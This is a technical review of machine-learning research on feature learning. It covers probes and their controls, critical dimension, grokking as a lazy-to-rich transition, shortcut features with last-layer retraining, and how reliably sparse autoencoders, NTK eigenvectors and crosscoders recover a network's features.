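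When the test data differ from the training data, whether feature learning helps depends on which features are useful for fitting the training set. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) held out a region of the inputs in an XOR task, and only rich networks generalised to it. Nam and colleagues got the opposite result by writing a code for the correct digit into the first ten pixels of every MNIST training image and a random code into every test image. A fully trained network relied on the code and generalised poorly, while one whose hidden layers kept their random starting weights used the whole image and did better.

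Rich training can also be harmful when the task changes. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) trained networks on data that changed over time and varied the richness setting smoothly. With richer settings, the features changed more and the networks forgot more of what they had learned earlier.

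## What the hidden layers contain and what the output layer uses

Test accuracy depends on both the hidden layers and the output layer, so a low score doesn't show which one caused it. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95 per cent of photographs. One hidden unit gives the bird type as h₁ = ±1, another gives the background as h₂ = ±1, and the output is ½h₁ + h₂. The output always has the same sign as h₂, so the network classifies 95 per cent of these photographs correctly, but only half of photographs whose backgrounds are unrelated to the birds.

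A second network that computes only h₂ would make the same predictions. A new readout would be enough to fix the first network, but the second would have to learn a new feature. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test the hidden layer without using the network's own readout.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to hidden activations. The method has three steps:

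1. Run the trained network on labelled examples and record the activations of one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from those activations, without changing the network's weights.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting.

A probe on the last hidden layer has the same form as the readout. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the readout uses the available features poorly.

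A probe's score can depend on which photographs it is tested on. A probe for bird type scores 100 per cent on the first network. On the second, it can use only the background, but it still scores 95 per cent if the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the test photographs. The difference between the networks becomes clear only on photographs whose backgrounds are unrelated to the birds, where the second probe scores 50 per cent.

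A low probe score is weak evidence that a feature is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present in a layer from information that a linear classifier can extract. For example, if two units compute x₁ and x₂, each ±1 and independent, the layer contains enough information to compute the product x₁x₂, but a linear classifier can get the product right for at most three of the four combinations.

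### Can a probe learn the task itself?

A high score can also be misleading, because hidden layers often preserve most of the information in their input, even when their weights are random. A powerful enough probe could then learn the task from scratch, and its accuracy would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

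| Probe | ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorises random tags very well. The control also changes the comparison between layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy, but layer 2 gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may give higher accuracy because individual words are easier to identify from its activations.

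Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which learned the random tags with 74 per cent accuracy. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. This measure also reflects the effort needed to learn the labels.

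Recent studies use other controls alongside random labels. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), which studies networks for nuclear physics data, probes on untrained networks did much better than a naive classifier, so only the improvement over an untrained network can count as learned. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model saw benchmark questions during training. It also compares each probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions.

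Some probes pass the random-label test easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks trained to track parity scored between 99.97 and 100 per cent, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance.

Even a valid probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. In the first bird network, a perfect probe for bird type ignores h₂, which determines every prediction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) similarly argues that the structure an accurate probe ignores may determine how the network behaves when the data change.

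### Critical dimension

A linear probe looks for one good way to separate the classes. Critical dimension measures how many ways would work. Chou and colleagues use it to follow the last hidden layer during training. The definition rests on a simple procedure:

1. Project the activations onto a random subspace with n dimensions.
2. Check whether a plane (or its equivalent in n dimensions) still separates the classes.
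3. Repeat with many random projections to find p(n), the share in which the classes remain separable.

The critical dimension is roughly the smallest n for which p(n) is at least one half. Its exact definition is the sum of 1 − p(n) over all n, which gives a similar value. For example, suppose p(n) is 0 up to n = 9, then ¼, ½ and ¾ for n = 10, 11 and 12, and 1 after that. The smallest n for which p(n) is at least one half is 11, and the sum is 10.5. Chou and colleagues compared the classes in pairs, with 30 examples from each class, and used a formula that is faster than trying many projections.

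A two-dimensional example shows what this adds to a probe. Suppose the activations of two classes are Gaussian with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both have standard deviation 1 along the first axis and σ along the second. The best classifier uses only the first axis, so its accuracy doesn't depend on σ. If the activations are projected onto a line at an angle θ to that axis, the accuracy is

Φ(2|cos θ| / √(cos²θ + σ² sin²θ)),

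where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| σ | Accuracy in the best direction | Accuracy at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% |

A perfectly fitted probe scores the same in all three cases, while the critical dimension rises with σ. A readout trained on limited data rarely finds the best direction exactly, so it does better when many directions in the layer work.

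Chou and colleagues also reproduced an experiment in which two-layer ReLU networks with fixed random readouts learned to classify Gaussian clouds. The scale factor that controls richness took five values from 1 to 16. Critical dimension ranked the five settings correctly throughout training and was lower in richer networks. Test accuracy was nearly the same for all five. The change in the weights and the alignment between the NTK and the labels ranked the settings incorrectly at some stages.

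This is good evidence that critical dimension measures richness, but it also shows that a lower value need not bring a noticeable gain in accuracy. Earlier work on the measure proved that accuracy rises as critical dimension falls, in a certain limit of large networks and datasets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a large rise.

### Grokking as a switch from lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay in grokking as a switch between two kinds of training. At first the network behaves like a kernel method with its initial NTK, which fits the training examples but generalises poorly. Later its features change and it finds a solution that works on new data. They expect grokking under three conditions:

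- The initial NTK is poorly aligned with the task.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- Training starts out lazy.

Their main example is a two-layer network with D inputs and the activation function h + (ε/2)h². The target is ½(β · x)², which depends on a single direction β. The initial NTK has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, so a kernel method needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, or 50,000 when D = 100 and ε = 0.1. A network that learns features can learn it from a number of examples proportional to D. With a training set between these two sizes, the network can generalise only by changing its features.

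The test loss in this example splits into three parts, which come from the overall size of the weights, their misalignment with β, and any linear function in the output. Early in training the network fits a linear function, which doesn't help on new data because the target has no linear part, and the test loss rises. It falls only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, when the weights begin to align with β. The network has no weight decay and its weights grow during training, so shrinking weights cannot explain the delay.

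The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that change one of the three conditions. Increasing α, a number that multiplies the network's output, made training lazier and lengthened the delay. A small α removed the delay, including on MNIST digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

Kumar and colleagues also changed the alignment while keeping α fixed, by using eigenvectors of the initial NTK as labels. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised.

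Later work has made the account more precise. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) rigorously analyses both the lazy and rich phases. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) tests a training method that weakens the kernel's bias towards directions with large eigenvalues. The method shortened the delay, as the account predicts.

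Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what could keep changing the features after the network has fitted its training data. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. In a two-layer ReLU network with no offsets, trained with squared error and an almost fixed kernel, the share of a target component left unlearned is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ is the component's eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, a component with eigenvalue 1 keeps an error of 2 per cent, while one with eigenvalue 0.02 keeps 50 per cent. In their simplified model of modular addition, this remaining error strengthens the kernel in the task's directions, which in turn reduces the error. The growth is smooth, but accuracy can jump if many unseen examples cross the boundary between a wrong and a right answer at about the same time.

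Pracher and colleagues tested the theory on modular addition with an 84 by 90 grid of learning rate and weight decay values. As predicted, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of the two. They note that linear models with fixed features can show the same timing, so this result alone is not evidence of feature learning. Frequency structure also continued to develop in the NTK after training accuracy had levelled off, which is more specific evidence of feature learning.

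### Progress before test accuracy rises

If features stayed fixed until test accuracy began to rise, critical dimension would stay constant until then. Chou and colleagues tested this prediction on addition modulo 113, sparse parity and permutation composition. In permutation composition, the network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to output the result of applying one after the other. They trained a fully connected network and a transformer three times each on every task.

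They defined the start of grokking as the point where test accuracy reached 5 per cent of its eventual maximum. For sparse parity, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent, they used 60 per cent accuracy instead. By then, roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the critical dimension's total fall had already happened on training data, and 5 to 50 per cent on test data, depending on the task and network.

The test figures are more informative, because a network can separate its training examples better just by memorising them. A fall of 50 per cent is clearly incompatible with fixed features, but a fall of 5 per cent is close to what a sudden switch would produce. The sparse parity results for transformers are also less reliable, because only one of the three runs showed clear grokking.

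These results rule out a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which nothing changes before the switch. They are less of a problem for a gradual version, since Kumar and colleagues vary laziness continuously and a network with a finite α is never completely lazy. Both accounts attribute the delay to features that develop more slowly than the network fits its training data. They differ on whether a fixed kernel describes the early stage well.

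The evidence from changing α is also less clear for transformers. With ordinary gradient descent and squared error, a larger α increases the size of each step, so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α². Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction doesn't suit the transformer experiments, which use cross-entropy loss and the optimiser AdamW. AdamW already rescales the gradients, so the correction makes the step sizes very different between values of α. A larger α delayed generalisation when the correction was used, but a smaller α delayed it when the learning rate was constant, which kept the steps comparable. Singh and colleagues also found that the features changed throughout training.

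Chou and colleagues argue that the readout contributes to the delay by adapting to the training examples before the features are ready. Their evidence is that the last hidden layer's kernel–label alignment was much higher on training data than on test data before grokking. The gap peaked around the time the network fitted its training set and shrank as test accuracy rose. Networks that didn't grok had much smaller gaps.

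This measure uses the hidden activations and the labels but not the readout weights. It describes what a new readout would tend to learn, so the bias it detects is partly in the hidden layer. Most of the networks that didn't grok also had more training data, which alone could have reduced the gap.

Fitting a new readout is a more direct test. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this on modular addition, the new readout generalised much earlier than the network's own, so the useful features were already present and the original readout was limiting the network's generalisation.

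### A delay caused by the training method

A late rise in test accuracy can also follow a period in which the features get worse. Chou and colleagues re-examined a known example of grokking on MNIST digits, in which a three-layer network starts with its initial weights multiplied by 6 and trains on only 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs. Its test accuracy reaches about 80 per cent, while a support vector machine, a standard classifier, can reach nearly 98 per cent on MNIST.

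During the long delay, the accuracy of a linear probe fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was damaging the representation. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout was overfitting. Both problems disappeared when Chou and colleagues used ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images. They conclude that the training recipe, rather than slow improvement in the features, caused the delay.

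The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from the large weights, because the control run also had ten times as much data. The 98 per cent figure has a similar problem, since the paper doesn't report how many images the support vector machine was trained on. But Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by changing only the output scale, so the small training set cannot fully explain the delay. The probe results also show that, in this case, there is damage rather than hidden progress in the period before test accuracy rises.

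### Double descent with noisy labels

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Researchers usually produce it by giving some training examples wrong labels. Chou and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 epochs, with 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels wrong.

When the network was trained on noisy labels, a linear probe on the hidden layer predicted the correct labels better than the network did, on both training and test images. The hidden layer therefore contained useful information that the readout wasn't using. As test accuracy fell, the probe's accuracy stopped improving and the critical dimension rose, so the features were deteriorating as well.

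When test accuracy recovered, the last layer's kernel was more closely aligned with the noisy training labels than with the correct ones. Chou and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong labels had come to dominate the readout's updates. That would explain why the readout performs worse than the probe, but not why test accuracy improves again. Without wrong labels, neither the double descent nor the warning signs appeared.

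### Shortcuts that hide a correct feature

In the bird example, the background is a shortcut. According to a condition derived in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns a shortcut first only if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the strength of the correct feature. If the shortcut matches the label in 95 per cent of examples, the correlation is 0.9, so the shortcut needs to be only about 11 per cent stronger than the correct feature.

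A shortcut can keep its influence after training has converged. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses a linear network whose data form clusters with perpendicular means. If all the means have length 1, the trained network's weight on a cluster's direction has size

π/(S + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and S is the average variance within clusters. For S = 1, a cluster with 95 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5 per cent gets 0.05. For S = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. When examples within a cluster vary a lot, the final network relies mainly on whatever distinguishes the largest clusters.

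A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the correct feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained networks on versions that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. A group is one combination of bird type and background, or one bird type when the background is grey.

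| Training photographs | Original test photographs | Grey test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with perfectly matching backgrounds does badly on the original photographs but recognises birds well when the backgrounds are removed. The network in the last row, which never had a background to rely on, also scores only 75.2 per cent on the original photographs, so a low score on them does not by itself prove that a network uses a shortcut.

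These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without this earlier training. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half showed the correct feature, which was a digit from a harder pair, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

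When the two halves always matched in training, the networks classified images entirely by the top half and scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A linear probe fitted to balanced data could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the halves matched in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, the probe worked well for all three. A network can therefore fail to learn a difficult feature if an easy shortcut is always available, but a few exceptions can be enough for it to learn both.

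### Retraining only the last layer

If the hidden layers contain the correct feature, replacing the last layer may be enough to repair the network. Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the hidden layers of a trained network fixed and fits a new last layer to a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The shortcut no longer predicts the label in this dataset, so the new layer has to give more weight to the correct feature. On standard tests, this simple method matched or outperformed the best existing methods.

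Other researchers later found that retraining could help even when the new dataset appeared to be as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using two image datasets and two text datasets. Within the usual training time, they found no strong evidence of neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same activations. They had first suspected collapse because it could bias the original readout towards the largest groups.

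They then varied the balance between groups in both stages of training while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first, and a less balanced dataset made the results worse. Retraining the last layer gave similar worst-group accuracy to training the whole network on data with the same balance. Across different balances, the correlation between these two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a set of online comments. The methods that had seemed to work without better balance improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong.

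Last-layer retraining is a good test of what the hidden layers contain only if the new data break the link between the shortcut and the label. If retraining fails on data where the shortcut still predicts the label, the hidden layers may still contain the correct feature. The result can also depend on how the new layer is fitted. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that probes rely less on shortcuts after whitening.

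## Feature directions in activations, tested against known features and by intervention

Probes need labels, so they can test only for properties that a researcher has already thought of. Other methods search for feature directions without labels. Researchers check these methods on small models whose feature directions they know, then apply them to language models, where nobody knows the true directions.

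### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues used a toy model to study superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The input x is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list of hidden values h, then tries to reconstruct it:

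h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The vector h is the sum of the columns of W, with column i multiplied by the value of feature i. Column i is therefore the true direction of feature i in activation space.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden value. The network can drop the second feature or store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂. If only x₁ is active, h is positive and the output is (x₁, 0). If only x₂ is active, h is negative and the output is (0, x₂). The reconstruction fails only when both features are active.

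If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error of this arrangement is p²/3. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its mean gives an error of p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error, second feature dropped | Error, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 |

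Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. It also depends on the ReLU, because a linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks. With 400 features and 30 hidden values, opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity, and other features formed triangles or pentagons. They say it is "very unclear" how far these patterns extend to real networks.

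A network that hasn't been trained for long enough can appear to have superposition. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy model with 20 features and 20 hidden values, so that every feature could have its own dimension. When features were zero 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of them appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network takes longer to separate them.

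### How well sparse autoencoders recover known directions

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to undo superposition. From a layer's activation vector a, it computes

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The entries of f are called latents, and they usually outnumber the activations. Training brings the reconstruction â close to the activations a and keeps most latents at zero. Some SAEs enforce this sparsity with a penalty on the latents, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction.

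Researchers score an SAE against known features by finding the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction. They count a feature as recovered if that cosine exceeds a threshold, often 0.8 or 0.9. Chance alone cannot explain cosines this high, because with 3,200 random decoder directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.34.

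In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the advantage of the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real networks, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct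 activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which, for example, a feature for "golden retriever" can be active only if the feature for "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

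This benchmark scores directions and activity separately. For directions, it pairs latents with features one to one and averages the absolute cosines between the pairs. For activity, it treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and computes the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects.

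The best SAE type reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract. The matching pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both feature directions and feature activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of the true features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

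These artificial activations are all sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so nonlinear features cannot explain the failures. Real networks, however, may have nonlinear features too. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly finds, from theory and synthetic tests, that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless the true features are extremely sparse.

### Does a matching direction do the work?

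A high cosine shows that a decoder direction is close to a true feature, but not that the latent is active when the feature is present, which depends on the encoder. Shuffling the decoder columns of a perfect SAE would still leave every feature with a decoder direction at a cosine of 1, but each latent would respond to one feature and write the direction of another.

The controls in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) include a shuffled decoder, SAEs with random weights, and a perfect SAE built from the true features. A useful benchmark should distinguish between these.

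Even without deliberate damage, SAEs can get better at recovering feature directions while getting worse at detecting when features are active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from one input to the next, the cosine score improved for every type of SAE while the F1 score fell. Strong activations made the directions easier to find, but weak ones were hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another comparison by Chanin, in which the latents' directions and activity matched the true features best at different levels of sparsity.

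Interventions test a latent more directly. In ablation, researchers set the latent to zero and measure how the network's output changes. In steering, they set it to a chosen value when the feature is absent. Bal applied both to a toy model that compressed 32 features into 8 hidden values. The model represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10.

Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on the toy model's activations. One kept 4 latents active and recovered all 22 features at a cosine of 0.90 or more. The other kept 13 active and was deliberately poor. For each of the 22 features, Bal chose the latent with the highest absolute cosine and then:

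1. presented inputs in which only that feature was active;
2. set the latent to zero and passed the result through the toy model's output stage;
3. divided the fall in the feature's own output by the average change in the other outputs.

The median ratio was 169 in the better SAE. It was zero in the poor one because 17 of the 22 chosen latents were never active when their feature was present, so setting them to zero changed nothing.

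The paper's headline figure of 77 per cent comes from these 17 latents. It is the share of all best matches, including poor ones, although the abstract describes it as a share of features that had passed the 0.90 threshold. Only one of the 17 had passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The figure therefore mostly shows that poor matches often fail to detect their features, which is much less surprising than the abstract's claim.

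Bal later repeated the experiment with a pipeline designed to give identical results on every run. This time 18 features in the poor SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of their latents were never active. In the better SAE, 2 of 22 were never active, as before. The repeat supports a smaller claim, that a few latents with nearly perfect cosines do not detect their features.

The two-feature toy model explains these cases. Suppose h = x₁ − x₂ and an SAE latent computes ReLU(h) with decoder direction +1. The latent responds only to the first feature, but the second feature's direction is −1, so its absolute cosine with the decoder direction is also 1. All the inactive matches in the repeat belonged to such opposite pairs. On one computer system, a borderline match made a fourth case in the poor SAE.

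In the better SAE, for example, one latent had an absolute cosine of 0.9997 with a feature that never activated it. Steering the latent to a negative value still raised the feature's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Monitoring a feature and changing it therefore require different tests, because a latent that is useless for detecting a feature can still be effective for controlling it.

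The scoring rule causes part of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign of the cosine, so they would not count an opposite direction as a match. Bal's test also examines only one latent per feature, so it could miss another that points the right way and does respond.

The study is small, with 22 features, two SAEs and one training run per SAE in the repeat. It tests features one at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when several are active together. In a check on GPT-2 small, an early language model, 7 of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the 7 matching latents was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. The larger benchmarks are better evidence of how often SAEs fail, while Bal's main contribution is showing how a nearly perfect cosine can be misleading.

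### Eigenvectors of the trained network's NTK

A trained network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) offers another way to look for features. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, computes this kernel on a set of inputs and finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each input, so Lin can compare it with a known feature's values on the same inputs. Lin's networks are not in the lazy regime, so the usual NTK theory doesn't guarantee a match.

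For a single eigenvector, the score is the absolute cosine similarity. For a group, Lin sums the squared cosines of the principal angles between the eigenvectors' space and the features' space. If the feature space has 28 dimensions, a perfect score is 28. As a baseline, Lin scores random vectors the same way.

The first test used a two-layer network that had grokked addition modulo 29. The eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56, each large enough to hold two families of 28 waves.

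| Block of eigenvectors | Best-matching known features | Score out of 28 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 56 | Waves in a and waves in b | 27.54 | 1.83 |
| Next 56 | Waves in a + b and waves in a − b | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The scores shown are for the waves in a and in a + b. There are 29² = 841 input pairs, so a random 56-dimensional space should score about 56 × 28/841 = 1.86 against 28 features, which agrees with the baseline.

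The two blocks provide very different evidence of learning. The first block already matched the waves in a and b before training, so its high score reflects the way the inputs are encoded. The first layer's kernel contains the factor x · x′, which is nonzero only when two pairs share a value of a or b. With random weights, the kernel hardly changes when all values of a or b shift by one, and waves are the eigenvectors of such shifts.

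The second block had little alignment with the waves in a + b at the start of training. Its alignment rose smoothly and changed fastest around epoch 75, near the start of grokking. Test accuracy finished rising by about epoch 100. A one-layer transformer gave a similar result, with its alignment also changing fastest near the start of grokking. Its top five eigenvectors for the output weights scored 3.97 out of 4 against the waves in a + b at the two frequencies it used, compared with 0.14 for random vectors.

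In these experiments, the kernel acquires the task's features as the network begins to generalise. The measure changes fastest at about the same time as accuracy rises, so it doesn't give early warning of generalisation. Computing it also requires knowing the waves already.

Lin also ran a first test on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 passages from a collection of simple stories. The target features were 14 grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. An automatic grammar tool supplied the labels.

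Lin computed the top 25 NTK eigenvectors at each of the model's 18 layers and compared them with the 25 directions along which the activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). For each property, Lin chose the best direction using half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5.

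The NTK scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties, and its average across all 14 was 0.03 higher. It scored 0.994 on nouns, compared with 0.964 for PCA, and 0.80 on plurals, compared with 0.72. The advantage is small, and PCA is a simple baseline. Lin didn't compare the method with an SAE because the passages contained too little text to train one. Lin also notes that the results are correlational. The experiments haven't shown that changing the model along an NTK eigenvector changes its behaviour as expected.

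*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* first shows that certain directions computed from a transformer's attention weights match the features in a model where researchers can observe them. To extend the test to models whose features are unknown, it derives a pattern that such a match should produce and finds evidence of that pattern in real models.

### Random baselines for language models

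The true feature directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers judge its SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores distinguish a normally trained SAE from one whose learning they had restricted. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, another fixed the encoder at random values, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

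They trained these SAEs on activations from language models, including Gemma-2-2B. The main scores were close:

| Score | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated rating of interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for interventions because it shows that changing an SAE's latents can alter a model's behaviour in the intended way even when the SAE was not free to learn the right directions during training. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has recovered the model's own features.

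The baselines do learn something. Even in the third, a direction can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it started perpendicular to. The results therefore show that learning more than the baselines do barely raises these scores, not that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. A high score needs to be compared with a baseline's.

### Following features through pretraining

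An SAE describes one network at one moment. If researchers train a separate SAE on each saved checkpoint of a language model, they then have to work out which latents correspond. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid this with a crosscoder, which learns one shared set of latents for all the checkpoints:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b), âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ.

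Here aₜ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint t, and Eₜ and Dₜ are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder. Each latent has one activation for a given piece of text but a separate decoder vector at every checkpoint. The training penalty grows with the length of these vectors, so a latent's vector shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint whose activations it doesn't help to reconstruct. Ge and colleagues use the vector's length to measure how strongly the latent's feature is present at that checkpoint.

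Researchers applied crosscoders with up to 98,304 latents to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from random initialisation to step 143,000. Some features existed at initialisation, suddenly weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those persisted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

The directions also turned near step 1,000, leaving a typical feature's decoder direction nearly perpendicular to what it had been before. The directions changed more slowly after that, and the final ones still resembled those just after the turn.

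This turn has more than one possible explanation. The analysis covers features that emerge during training, most of which are weak or absent before step 1,000, so their early decoder vectors may contain little information about any real feature. An early vector unrelated to the later one would almost always be nearly perpendicular to it in the model's 768 dimensions. The whole activation space could also rotate while later layers adjust to compensate, which would turn every feature without changing what the model computes. The growth in vector length is therefore clearer evidence that features form at this stage than the change in direction is.

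The loss fell rapidly before most of these crosscoder features appeared. During this early period, which Ge and colleagues call the statistical learning phase, the model learned how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. They call the later period the feature learning phase. This order is the reverse of silent alignment, in which the weights turn towards the right directions before the loss falls.

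More complex features tended to emerge later. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around training steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 features in the smaller model, a feature's complexity, as rated by another language model, had a correlation of only 0.31 with when it peaked.

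### What replaces the known directions

Ge and colleagues checked the length measure by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether each crosscoder latent was active. Probe error was lower for features with longer decoder vectors (average correlation −0.87), which supports using length as a measure of feature strength. But the labels came from the crosscoder, so the test cannot show that its latents are the features the model uses.

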